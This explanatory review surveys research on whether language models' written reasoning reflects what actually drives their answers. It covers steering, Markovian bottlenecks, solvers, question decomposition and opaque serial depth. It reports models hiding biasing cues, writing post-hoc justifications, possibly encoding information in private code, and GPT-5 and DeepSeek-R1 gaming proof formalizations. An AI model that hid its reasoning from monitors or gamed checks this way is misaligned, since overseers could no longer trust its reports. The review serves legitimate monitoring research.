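On GPQA, steering changed whether the model mentioned the cue in more than a third of responses. It removed a mention nearly as often as it added one, and the net gain is within the margin of error. For the other cues on GPQA, gains ranged from 1 point for the grading code to 18 points for the unauthorised tip. The differences between datasets are hard to interpret because the researchers steered at layer 10 for MMLU, layer 3 for BBH and layer 15 for GPQA.

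The MMLU result is the strongest evidence for steering. Acknowledgment of the cue rose from 62% to 89%, while cue use rose only from 32% to 35%. That increase in cue use is far too small to explain the rise in acknowledgment, as it would have to if the vector had just made the cue more prominent and so led the model to follow it more often. On GPQA, with the four cues pooled, cue use went from 71% to 70%.

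Not all of the new mentions disclosed an influence, however. The test set had 160 MMLU questions, so the published rates imply about 43 more acknowledgments with steering than without. About 18 of these were in responses that chose the cued option, and about 25 were in responses that didn't. In those 25, the model may have considered the professor's opinion and rejected it, or it may have mentioned something that played no part in its answer. The judge's labels don't distinguish these cases, because it accepted any reference to the cue. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the labels against human ones.

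### Transfer and side effects

A vector built with one cue worked about as well on the others. The gain depended on which dataset the researchers applied the vector to and hardly at all on which dataset it came from. Across pairs of datasets, the effect of a vector from another dataset correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the target dataset's own vector, but at only 0.22 with the effect the same vector had on the dataset it came from. Some of the 0.97 comes from measuring both effects on the same questions. When the researchers split the questions in half to remove this overlap, the correlation fell to 0.75, and they attribute the rest of the gap to small samples.

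The four recipes also gave similar results, with gains on MMLU between 24 and 28 points. This means that templates can replace hundreds of labelled responses, but it also makes the effect harder to explain. On GPQA, the two optimised vectors were almost at right angles to the other two, so the model doesn't seem to have a single direction that represents openness about cues. The study didn't test a random direction of the same length, so the effect might come from disturbing the activations in general. The low rate of lost acknowledgments on MMLU is evidence against this, because a general disturbance should have removed mentions as well as adding them.

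In Gemma-3 12B, the gain was also about the same at steering strengths of α = 2.5, 5 and 7.5, so the study doesn't show where the effect begins or levels off.

Steering lowered accuracy by at most 7 points. The largest drop was for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, where steering also had its greatest benefit. Cue use rose slightly there, which may explain part of the drop, since every cue pointed to a wrong answer. Steering also made degenerate text, such as loops and incoherent passages, 2 to 3 points more common on average.

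### Why a 46% recovery rate is a different measure

The study builds on *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* by Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026), who steered models trained to reason at length. They report recovering monitorability in up to 46% of cases, with collateral effects below 5%. They also found that vectors built from text the model had not written worked about as well as vectors built from the model's own text, which agrees with the later result for templates.

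The figures of 46% and 26 points don't show that the earlier method works better, because they are calculated differently. Nguyen and colleagues explain that Occhipinti and colleagues count recoveries only among responses that were unfaithful before steering, and report responses that got worse separately. Nguyen and colleagues divide by all responses and subtract the ones that got worse. For example, without steering, 45% of Gemma-3 12B's responses on GPQA failed to mention the professor. Steering fixed 22% of all responses, about half of those that had failed. This is a recovery rate of 49% by the first measure and a net gain of 6 points by the second.

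The overall benefit of steering also depends on how common the problem was, which a recovery rate doesn't measure. Suppose 10 of 100 responses hide a cue, steering recovers 46% of them, and 5% of the other 90 stop mentioning the cue. The gain is 4.6 responses and the loss is 4.5. At the same rates, if 50 responses had hidden the cue, the gain would be 23 and the loss 2.5.

### Steering explanations of two-step questions

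Cue tests measure only disclosure. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) instead compared a model's explanations with its activations. They used two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The intermediate step is Ingmar Bergman, and the answer is Sweden. After the model answered, they asked it to explain its answer and noted the intermediate step it named. They then used a method that has the model put its own activations into words to check whether the same name was present while it processed the question. If it was, they called the explanation faithful.

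Researchers built a steering vector from the difference between faithful and unfaithful explanations and tested it on three Gemma 2 models. It made 9–11% of the unfaithful explanations faithful. Subtracting a vector that other researchers had built for hallucination corrected 9–10%, and subtracting one for deceptiveness corrected about 4%.

The success rate varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of failure. In some cases, which were rare, the model answered correctly and its activations contained the right name, but its explanation gave a different one. Steering made 40–58% of these explanations faithful. In others, the explanation gave the right name but the activations showed no sign of it, as if the model had gone directly from the film to the country. Steering succeeded in only 1–2% of these cases. So steering seems able to help a model report a step it has carried out,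 but very rarely supplies a missing one. Because the explanations came after the answers, steering could not have made the answers depend on them.

### From disclosure to dependence

In the cue experiments, steering a model to write about the cue does not ensure that its answer depends on what it has written, even though the reasoning comes before the answer. The model can still get its answer directly from the question. Suppose a steered model writes "a Stanford professor favours C", works through some chemistry and answers C. If someone deleted the sentence about the professor, the model might still answer C, because the professor's opinion is also in the prompt.

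The vector also influences the answer slightly through the stored keys and values, bypassing the text. The vector is the same for every question, so it can't encode the answer to a particular one, but it could bias the model towards some answers over others.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful just because it never mentions a hint, and they recommend adding tests based on causal mediation and corruption. If a hint guides a model's steps without being mentioned, the answer may still depend on those steps. Steering the model to mention the hint would then improve disclosure without making the answer more dependent on the reasoning.

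A better test would steer the model and then corrupt its reasoning. In the example, a researcher could change the sentence in the reasoning to "a Stanford professor favours B", leave the prompt unchanged, and ask for the answer. If the model switches to B, it took the professor's opinion from its own reasoning. If it stays with C, it may have taken the opinion from the prompt, relied on the chemistry, or noticed that the prompt and the reasoning conflict.

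To interpret the result, researchers should also give the same altered text to an unsteered model, which may follow the text to some extent anyway. They should also test a model steered with a random vector, because disturbing the activations can change answers by itself. It would also help to steer the model only while it reasons in one condition and only while it answers in another, because steering can affect both the reasoning the model writes and how much it uses that reasoning to answer.

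### Steering for dependence itself

Nobody appears to have published this test for a vector built to increase acknowledgment. A few researchers have tried steering directly to make answers depend more on the reasoning, and their results conflict.

Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) made the first attempt, in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, with discouraging results. They measured faithfulness by truncating the reasoning, and scored it as more faithful if the answer took shape gradually as steps were added. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they trained a probe on each attention head, one of the units within a layer that run attention in parallel, to tell high-scoring reasoning from low-scoring reasoning. They then edited the 2, 4 or 8 heads with the best probes by pushing each head's output along its probe's direction.

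Steering activations raised the score marginally at most and tended to lower accuracy. The best choice of heads, number of heads and steering strength also differed between datasets, so a setting that helped on algebra problems could not simply be reused on questions about common misconceptions. One possible reason is that the score describes a whole piece of reasoning, in which only a few steps may matter.

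Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, built their vector from single steps. Their score for a step s averages two effects on the probability of the model's final answer y:

score(s) = ½ · ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| ).

C stands for the earlier steps, and a prime marks a version with slightly altered numbers. The model sees the question throughout. The first term is the usual corruption test. The second repeats that test with the earlier steps altered, which detects a step that matters only as a backup, such as a second calculation of the same figure. Most steps scored very low. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME problems, only 2.3% scored above 0.7.

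Zhao and colleagues made a steering vector by subtracting the mean activation of steps that scored zero from that of steps that scored at least 0.9. They then found cases in which a model still answered correctly after they had corrupted a step. In those cases, they added the vector at the tokens of the corrupted step and asked for the answer immediately. If the vector makes the model use the corrupted step, its answer should become wrong. This happened in 50–56% of cases with the Qwen model, depending on the dataset, compared with 2–4% for a random vector. With a Llama model, it happened in 14–38% of cases. These figures are for whichever layer worked best.

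Any wrong answer counted as a success, even one that did not follow from the corrupted step, so some of the flips may reflect confusion rather than dependence on the reasoning. The comparison with random vectors makes this less likely for Qwen, but it gives weaker support in the reverse test, where the researchers subtracted the vector to make a model ignore a corrupted step that had misled it. This restored the right answer in 91% of cases for a small Nemotron model on AIME, but a random vector did so in 77%.

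In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues picked cases in which the early reasoning contained errors, a later check was correct, and the model ignored the check and answered wrongly. Adding the vector at the check's tokens recovered the right answer in up to 51% of these cases. This result is harder to explain as confusion, because garbling the check would hardly have helped the model. The model had probably begun to use the check.

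Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, had much less success. They corrupted one reasoning step, cut off everything after it and let the model continue. Gemma-2-9B followed the error in 4% of continuations on school mathematics and 41% on BBH, which was harder for it. Otherwise it reached the right answer, either by correcting the error openly or without mentioning it. Probes could predict from the activations which of the three would happen. But steering along a probe's direction did not change the model's behaviour at any layer or strength they tried, in more than 11,000 generations.

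Steering along eight directions at once changed, at the strongest setting, about 25% of the cases in which the model had been following the error. It had no effect on the cases in which the model had silently passed over the error, which are the ones that would have to change for the model's answers to depend on its written reasoning.

The two studies differ in ways that might account for the conflict. Zhao and colleagues made the model answer immediately after the corrupted step, whereas Jia and Mu let it continue writing, so it had a chance to recover. The studies also derived their vectors from different contrasts, one between steps with large and small effects, the other between kinds of behaviour after an error. Both interventions left the question available to the model. Even with the best layer and the most responsive model, 44–50% of answers stayed right despite the corrupted step,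 and the model could have worked those out from the question or the earlier steps.

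## Making the model answer from its reasoning alone

In the steering experiments, the model always had access to the question. With a text bottleneck, it has access to the question only while it writes its reasoning, so when it answers, it can't use any fact from the question that it didn't write down.

### Masking the question or starting again

The quick way to hide the question is to mask it, which blocks attention to its tokens while the model writes its answer. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), a study of what models keep in their caches, uses such masks and notes that they don't change the stored keys and values or any computation done before the mask took effect. The activations stored with the reasoning can therefore still carry information about the question to the answer.

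The more thorough way is to re-encode the reasoning. The researcher discards the cache and gives the model the reasoning as plain text in a new prompt. The model then computes new keys and values from that text, so only the wording passes from the first stage to the second. This extra pass takes little time compared with writing the reasoning, because a transformer can process existing text in parallel but has to generate new text one token at a time.

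Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much those leftover activations can matter in *MEMENTO*, although they were trying to save memory. Their models write a block of reasoning, summarize it in a short note and continue with the block deleted from the cache. In the training data, a block averages about 1,150 tokens and a note about 194. The model writes each note while the block is still in view, and keeps the note's keys and values after the block is deleted. When the researchers recomputed those keys and values from the note's text without the block, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems fell by 15 percentage points. Recomputing doesn't change a note's words, so the stored activations must have been helping. Probes could also recover information about the block that the note's text didn't contain.

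Some of the 15 points may reflect unfamiliarity, because the models had trained only with the original activations in place. But a model that trains with a mask can learn to use whatever the mask doesn't block. Kontonis and colleagues also describe methods that compress reasoning into "gist" tokens with no readable content, so the activations carry all of the reasoning.

Several systems already rebuild the context from text after each chunk of reasoning. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a model continues its reasoning from a state of constant size, so that computation doesn't grow with the square of the reasoning's length. The system's name is easily confused with that of the main method below, but it is meant to reduce computation, not to make answers depend on the reasoning.

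### The Markovian design

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained models to work with a text bottleneck. A process is Markovian if what happens next depends only on its current state and not on how it got there. In this case the state is the reasoning. With A for the question, B for the reasoning and C for the answer, an ordinary model and a Markovian one differ in a single place:

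- ordinary: P(B | A) · P(C | A, B)
- Markovian: P(B | A) · P(C | B)

The same transformer, with weights θ, produces both the reasoning and the answer. Viteri and colleagues write u for the model when it produces reasoning and π when it answers.

Without training, a model does badly under this arrangement because it doesn't write for a reader who can't see the question. When Llama 3.1 8B had to add fifteen numbers, the untrained model used up its tokens on general advice, such as adding the numbers in groups, and never added any of them, so a reader couldn't get the answer from its text. After training, the model wrote "1 + 47 = 48. 48 + 35 = 83" and so on up to the correct result, "The answer is 761", then rambled until it ran out of tokens.

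The reward for a piece of reasoning is

R = ln π(answer | reasoning) − ln π′(answer | reasoning′),

where the primes stand for a frozen copy of the original model and the reasoning that this copy wrote for the same question. If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the frozen copy gives it 0.05, the reward is ln 16, or about 2.77. The reward depends only on how well the reasoning predicts the correct answer. It takes no account of whether the steps are valid or whether the model needed them.

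Choosing a word is a discrete step, so the researchers can't pass gradients back through the text and use reinforcement learning instead. Most reinforcement learning treats the reward as independent of the model's weights. Here the weights affect the reward directly, because the same model also answers, and so the gradient has two terms:

∇E[R] = E[ R · ∇ ln u(reasoning | question) + ∇R ].

The first term makes the model more likely to write reasoning that earned a high reward. The second makes it better at answering from the reasoning it has written.

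### One training step

One of the school mathematics problems says that the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and asks for the difference, which is 108. In each training step, the model writes several pieces of reasoning for the same question. Suppose it writes four, and that after re-encoding each one it gives 108 the probabilities below. The frozen copy writes one piece and gives 108 a probability of 0.05. (All the probabilities are invented.)

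| Reasoning | Probability of 108 | Reward | Standardised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 2.77 | +1.34 |
| Second | 0.4 | 2.08 | +0.45 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1.39 | −0.45 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.69 | −1.34 |

The researchers calculate the last column by subtracting the average reward, 1.73, from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.77. The idea comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same question. The frozen copy's result shifts all four rewards by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels it. The copy's answer probability is therefore useful for tracking progress but doesn't affect the update.

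Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss with three parts. The first uses the standardised rewards to make the first two pieces of reasoning more likely and the other two less likely. The second raises the log-probability of 108 after all four pieces, giving the poor ones the same weight as the others.

The third part is a KL penalty, which raises the loss as the model's distribution over reasoning drifts from the frozen copy's. Viteri and colleagues multiply the drift by 0.1, so a drift of 2 nats (units of natural logarithm) adds 0.2 to the loss. Without a restraint like this, training both jobs together could produce a private code in which an odd phrase stands for 108. The frozen copy would assign that phrase a low probability, so the penalty discourages the code. The researchers compared several versions of their training, but none without the penalty, so we don't know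 how much it contributes. The penalty also doesn't rule out hidden content in ordinary-looking text, which needs separate checks.

### What the length caps prevent

The reasoning is also limited to 50 tokens for SVAMP (simple arithmetic word problems) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions), 100 for GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and 150 for MMLU and the sums of fifteen numbers. In another task, the model reads 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, writes 50 tokens, and then predicts the next 100 tokens of the article.

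On Wikipedia text, the cap forces the model to compress, since it can't repeat 200 tokens in 50. The cap does much less on short questions. The frog problem is 33 words long, so the model could copy all of it into the reasoning, then solve it from the copy and ignore everything else it wrote. The model would again be answering directly from the question, though readers could see the copy in its reasoning.

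The cap also can't stop the model from writing only the answer, which may take a single token. Viteri and colleagues argue that the model can't work out the answer while it reads the question, so it has to do so in its reasoning. That argument is convincing for a sum of fifteen numbers, but much less so for a science question that the model can answer at once.

Tightening the caps might backfire. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) mentions theoretical arguments that a stricter bottleneck could make a model more likely to hide information in its text.

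### What hiding the question costs

To measure how hiding the question affects the model's scores, Viteri and colleagues trained a second Llama model in the same way but let it see both the question and the reasoning when it answered. The table compares the two models. Its last column gives the instruction-tuned model's scores from Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card, which were measured without these length caps on reasoning.

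| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Trained, question hidden | Trained, question visible | Published by Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 | 84.5 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 | 73.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 |
| SVAMP | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 | – |
| Fifteen-number sums | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | – |
| Mean | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 | – |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, but nearly all of the drop came from two of the five sets, GSM8K (6 points) and MMLU (13 points). On ARC, SVAMP and the sums, the difference between the two models was within the margin of error.

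Viteri and colleagues don't explain the MMLU result. The answers to many exam questions depend on the exact wording of the question and its options, which has to fit into 150 tokens along with the reasoning. ARC questions also have options but are easier, and if the model already knows the answer, it only has to write that down.

The training recipe also affects the size of the gap. Without the second gradient term, the model with the hidden question reached 62.2% on GSM8K, only a point below the model that could see the question. An unnormalised version of the training reached 62.8% on MMLU, which would cut the MMLU gap to 6 points. Choosing the best of several recipes for the hidden-question model biases the comparison in its favour, because the other model had only one. No single recipe was best everywhere. Dropping the second gradient term lowered accuracy on the sums from 98% to 81%,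 and mean accuracy from 66.6% to 62.0%. A version that compared rewards with a moving average of earlier ones collapsed in training and scored zero on GSM8K and SVAMP.

Training raised accuracy on GSM8K from 19.6% to 57.1%, but Meta reports 84.5% for the same model when it can reason at greater length with the question in view. On MMLU, the model scored 21.4% before training, which is worse than guessing among four options. It was probably failing at the format rather than the subject matter, and training mostly taught it to write a short text that makes sense without the question.

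The published scores also help separate the loss caused by hiding the question from other losses. On GSM8K, the trained model that cannot see the question scores 27 points below Meta's figure, and the one that can see it scores 21 points below. Most of the loss therefore comes from the short reasoning or from something else the two trained models share. On MMLU, hiding the question accounts for most of the loss, 13 of the 17.5 points. These comparisons are rough because Meta used its own evaluation software and put eight worked examples in its GSM8K prompts.

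Since both trained models had the same caps, the 3.6-point loss in accuracy comes from hiding the question from a model that reasons in 50 to 150 tokens. Current reasoning models write thousands of tokens. At that length the loss might well disappear, but only because the model could restate the whole question in its reasoning, and the bottleneck would then have little effect.

The method also works on some other models, though unevenly. Qwen3 4B rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K and from 39.8% to 85.0% on ARC, but only from 0% to 0.5% on the fifteen-number sums, where Llama reached 98%.

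### Whether the answers depend more on the reasoning

Viteri and colleagues then damaged both models' reasoning in five ways. They deleted random tokens, replaced random characters, replaced digits, and cut text from the front or the back. They applied each kind of damage at five strengths, from 20% to 100%, and measured how much less probable the right continuation became.

On Wikipedia, the model that answered from its reasoning alone lost 0.235 nats more than the other model at 20% damage, and 0.981 nats more at 100%. A loss of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7. On the question sets, the researchers measured accuracy instead. There the model with the hidden question lost 8.9 points more on average, with a large spread:

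| Question set | Extra loss of accuracy with the question hidden (points) |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +25.0 |
| SVAMP | +11.2 |
| GSM8K | +5.3 |
| MMLU | +4.4 |
| Fifteen-number sums | −1.5 |

They take this as evidence that the answers rely more heavily on the reasoning. But the comparison model could still see the question, so it could use that when someone damaged its reasoning. The other model couldn't, so we should expect a gap even if the training had no effect on how either model uses its reasoning.

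In the Wikipedia results at 100% damage, the gap mostly measures how useful the article is. Deleting every token, cutting everything from the front and cutting everything from the back all leave an empty text, and all three produced a gap of about 1.26 nats. Neither model has any reasoning left, and only one has 200 tokens of the article. The results at 20% damage are better evidence because most of the reasoning survives, but they have the same problem to a lesser degree.

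The sums are the exception because even the model that could still see the fifteen numbers couldn't add them up without written working. Replacing 20% of the characters in the reasoning made both models lose about half of their correct answers. Viteri and colleagues suggest that seeing the right numbers next to garbled sums may even have made the first model's answers slightly worse. When a task already forces a model to work in writing, hiding the question adds no further dependence. Hiding it adds the most on ARC, presumably because the model that could see those questions could often answer them without its reasoning.

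Each model was tested only under the conditions it was trained in, and swapping the conditions would be more informative. If the model trained without the question still follows damaged reasoning when it can see the question, then training has taught it to rely on its written reasoning. If it instead uses the question to recover the right answer, it relies on that reasoning only when the question is hidden.

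This hardly matters to someone who plans to keep the bottleneck in place. Whatever a corruption test finds, re-encoding guarantees that the answer depends on the text and the model's general knowledge. If the answer stays the same after the text is corrupted, the model must have got it from the remaining text or guessed it. But anyone who hopes to train a model this way and then run it without the bottleneck would need to know whether it still relies on the text.

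### Whether other models can use the reasoning

If Llama had developed a private code, its reasoning should be of little use to other models. Viteri and colleagues checked this on GSM8K by giving Llama's reasoning to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and the much older and smaller GPT-2, and measuring the probability each assigned to the correct answer. During training, the reasoning became more useful to all three, roughly in step with its usefulness to Llama. In the Wikipedia task, Mistral's reasoning likewise became more useful to Llama.

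The researchers conclude that the models were reasoning in ordinary language, since GPT-2 should be unable to decode anything sophisticated. The result is good evidence that the text contains the answer in a form other models can read, but weaker evidence about the steps. The trained model's solution to the frog problem ends by stating that the largest frog weighs 108 more pounds, and a model as weak as GPT-2 probably gains more from copying that number than from following the division and subtraction before it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that models given finished reasoning generally take their answer mostly from the one stated in it, even when the intermediate steps were genuine reasoning.

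A stricter check would delete the stated answer before passing the reasoning to another model, as Chen and colleagues did with ordinary models. With the question hidden, this would test whether the steps contain enough information for the other model to work out the answer.

### Reasoning that is sufficient but written afterwards

Viteri and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their method. The bottleneck makes the reasoning sufficient for the answer, but the model could still settle on an answer while reading the question and write post-hoc reasoning to fit it. They think the KL penalty and the length caps make this unlikely, but they don't claim full faithfulness.

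They are surely right about the fifteen-number sums, because the untrained model got only 1% and needs written steps to do better. I am less confident about ARC, where neither safeguard helps much.

Llama can answer most ARC questions without reasoning first. A cap of 50 tokens leaves little room to work out an answer, but plenty to justify one. The KL penalty keeps the reasoning close to what the frozen copy would have written, which may itself be post-hoc. The bottleneck does not prevent post-hoc reasoning. Running probes like those of Cox and colleagues on a model trained with the bottleneck would give some idea of how often it happens.

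Cues can get through the bottleneck in the same way. If a professor's opinion leads the model to write an argument for C that never mentions the professor, the model will answer C from the text alone, and the reasoning still won't reveal the cue.

### Handing the last step to a solver

In an older design, an ordinary computer program carries out the final step. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates each question into code with comments in plain English. A solver, such as a Python interpreter, then runs the code to get the answer. For a question about three parked cars and two more arriving, the model writes a few sub-questions and a line of Python for each, and the interpreter returns 5.

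The solver never sees the question, and unlike a language model reading vague reasoning, it can't fill gaps with guesses or general knowledge. Its answer therefore depends more strictly on the reasoning than a language model's would. Using the language model Codex, Lyu and colleagues' method was more accurate than ordinary visible reasoning on 9 of the 10 benchmarks they chose, with relative gains from 3.4% on planning to 21.4% on working out family relationships. But these tasks translate fairly well into code. *FLARE* (2024) reports that the method struggles when a problem is hard to formalise and calls for common sense.

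The guarantee covers only what happens after the model has written the code, and Lyu and colleagues don't claim that the translation into code is interpretable. If the question is whether a pear would sink in water, the language model supplies both densities from memory, and the solver only compares them. In the main experiments, the English comments didn't have to match the code either. *Logic-LM* (2023), which does something similar for logic problems, describes its reasoning as faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly.

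Recent models don't always meet that condition. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 logic problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. When the models translated and proved in one step, the researchers found no systematic cheating. They then split the work into two stages and told the models not to change the translation once the proof began. Over three runs of each problem, GPT-5 added new assumptions during the proof stage in 107 cases. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, it had assumed the conclusion.

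That failure was possible because the second stage could rewrite the translation, and a stricter set-up would prevent it. The second stage could also see the original problem, so this was not a true bottleneck. DeepSeek-R1's errors are more worrying. It almost never changed the translation afterwards, but it sometimes mistranslated the problem. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that a certain reading of a premise "would make the theorem trivial", and it chose that reading. The proof was valid and followed from the translation alone, so even a second stage that saw only the translation and could not change it would have accepted the proof.

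### Answering sub-questions separately

While the designs so far restrict what the model can see when it gives its final answer, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) restricted what it could see while producing the reasoning, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. For example, to find out whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, their model first writes two sub-questions that ask when each band formed. It answers each one in a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other sub-question. It is then given the original question again with the answers, 1996 and 2004, and picks an option.

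They compared this with ordinary reasoning and with a version in which the model writes the same kind of sub-questions and answers in a single context. They tested all three methods on one Anthropic model, using 1,200 questions from four sets.

| | Ordinary reasoning | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
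| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Most of the extra sensitivity to mistakes came from the question-and-answer format, since the sensitivity appeared even with a single context. Separate contexts mattered most when the user suggested a wrong answer. A sub-question about when a band formed doesn't include the user's opinion, so that opinion can't influence the sub-answer. In a single context, the question-and-answer format made the model more susceptible to the suggestion than ordinary reasoning did.

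The separation lowered accuracy by about 4 points compared with ordinary reasoning, possibly in part because the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense on their own, then repeated them without fixing the problem. The prompt could also still influence the model directly, because the model saw all of it when choosing the sub-questions and again when giving the final answer. This may be why a suggestion still lowered accuracy by 9 points.

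A designer could combine Radhakrishnan and colleagues' method with the text bottleneck, since they block different parts of that route. The model would answer the sub-questions in separate contexts, then answer the original question from a text containing only those results and a neutral restatement of the question. A biased choice of sub-questions could still skew the final answer, but a reader could at least see which sub-questions the model had generated.

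## Limiting how much a model can work out without writing

Designers can leave the question in view instead of hiding it, and rely on the problem taking more steps than the model can perform between one written token and the next. The model then can't answer just by looking back at the question. This works only for problems above a certain difficulty, so its value depends on how high that threshold is and whether it changes.

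### Why a fixed number of layers forces writing

A model might be given a row of five numbered cups and a list of moves, each of which rearranges them, and be asked for the final arrangement. Writing down the arrangement after every move makes this easy, because each line is one small step from the line before. If the model has to answer at once, it has only the layers of a single pass to work out the result.

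Those layers can process more than one move each. If each layer can merge pairs of neighbouring moves, the first turns eight moves into four, the second turns four into two, and the third turns two into one. Eight moves therefore take three layers, and 128 moves take seven. But the number of layers needed still grows with the length of the list, while the model has a fixed number. Beyond some length, the model has to write down intermediate results, because that is the only way to return them to its lower layers.

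A calculation that never passes through a written token can't have more steps than the model has layers, however long the text is. Activations stored with the reasoning don't raise this limit, because each layer takes input only from the layer below it.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering. In the table, n is the length of the input.

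| Tokens written first | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the class TC⁰, problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve |
| About log n | At most the class L, problems that need very little memory |
| About n | Any task of following a finite-state machine, which updates a single state as it reads each symbol |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the class P, problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

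The cup problem is a finite-state task, with the arrangement as the state, so the model can solve it once it can write about one token per move. A logarithmic number of tokens adds little. Even with that many, a transformer can't in general tell whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links.

The results about what transformers can't do depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, which contains the finite-state tasks. They also assume that the model's numbers have limited precision, which grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The results about what transformers can do assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation step. They establish that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

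He, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked in *Ceiling of a Task* what a trained transformer can do without the content of its reasoning. They define a task's *ceiling* as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. If the reasoning is replaced with text that doesn't depend on that reasoning, such as a restatement of the question, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. This holds however the model was trained, and even though the question is still in its input.

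If the cup problem allows only moves with an even number of swaps, 60 arrangements are possible. For long enough lists, and assuming TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the ceiling on accuracy is then one in 60, the same as guessing. He and colleagues trained small transformers on an abstract version of this problem with 8 to 128 moves. Models that wrote the running result solved every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased it. Models that wrote nothing succeeded only up to a certain length, which increased with the number of layers.

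For enforcing dependence, this is stronger than a corruption test because it rules out every way of answering without the reasoning. But "long enough" may be very long for a model with a hundred layers, and few practical tasks have a known limit on how much a model can work out without writing. Adding a list of numbers, for example, has a fixed-depth solution in theory. Llama needed written steps to add fifteen numbers under the text bottleneck, but a later model could learn to do it without them. The theorem also doesn't require the reasoning to be readable, so a model could write it in a private code.

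Erasing the reasoning lowered the accuracy of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points on competition mathematics, where the limit on what a model can work out without writing is unknown. These losses show that the models needed their reasoning, but not that every transformer would.

### What meaningless tokens can add

Some models answer better after writing tokens with no content, such as a row of dots. Such tokens reproduced some of the gains from reasoning in two 2024 studies that He and colleagues cite, one by Pfau and colleagues and one by Goyal and colleagues. But Lanham and colleagues found no gain from dots in their model.

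The fixed-depth argument explains how dots could help and why the help is limited. Each dot gives the model another position to compute at, so it can run more calculations in parallel. But the dots are the same whatever the model computes, so they can't carry an intermediate result back to the lower layers. Extra dots might help a model check many candidate answers at once, but they can't help it follow an arbitrarily long list of cup moves.

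The accuracy of He and colleagues' small transformers fell to chance under all three content-free replacements they tried. Open reasoning models also fell to chance when they had to answer the same problem, stated in words, without their reasoning.

Filler matters because a model could write sensible-looking sentences and use them only as extra positions for computation. The theorem rules this out only for tasks where the model's accuracy is above the task's ceiling.

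### Measuring how many steps can go unseen

Counting layers gives a rough idea of how much a model can do between tokens, but what counts as a layer differs between architectures. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead counts elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of these operations that doesn't pass through something readable, such as a written token.

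The simplest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes two operations in sequence, multiplying the input by a weight and then applying a simple function. The second takes four, because it multiplies, adds four numbers in pairs over two rounds, and then applies the function. The output takes three, because it multiplies and then adds over two rounds. The network's depth is the total number of sequential operations, 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

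The same method gives 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, each at its maximum text length. These are upper bounds, because a better arrangement of the calculation might have fewer steps. Each step is an elementary operation rather than a reasoning step in the ordinary sense, and an inference that takes a person one line may require hundreds of these operations.

Researchers at Redwood Research developed a variant in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. For a standard transformer, they estimate the depth as

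L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the number of activations per token at each layer, S the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 60 layers, 4,096 activations and 131,072 tokens, this comes to 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling d adds only 240, whereas doubling the layers doubles the total. (The variant allows more powerful elementary operations, so its figures aren't comparable with the ones for Gemma above.)

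By this measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly for years. A change of architecture could increase it much faster. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before writing a token, so its depth is the depth of one loop times the number of loops. A model that reasons in activations feeds its last layer's output back in as the next input, so a thousand such steps multiply its depth by a thousand.

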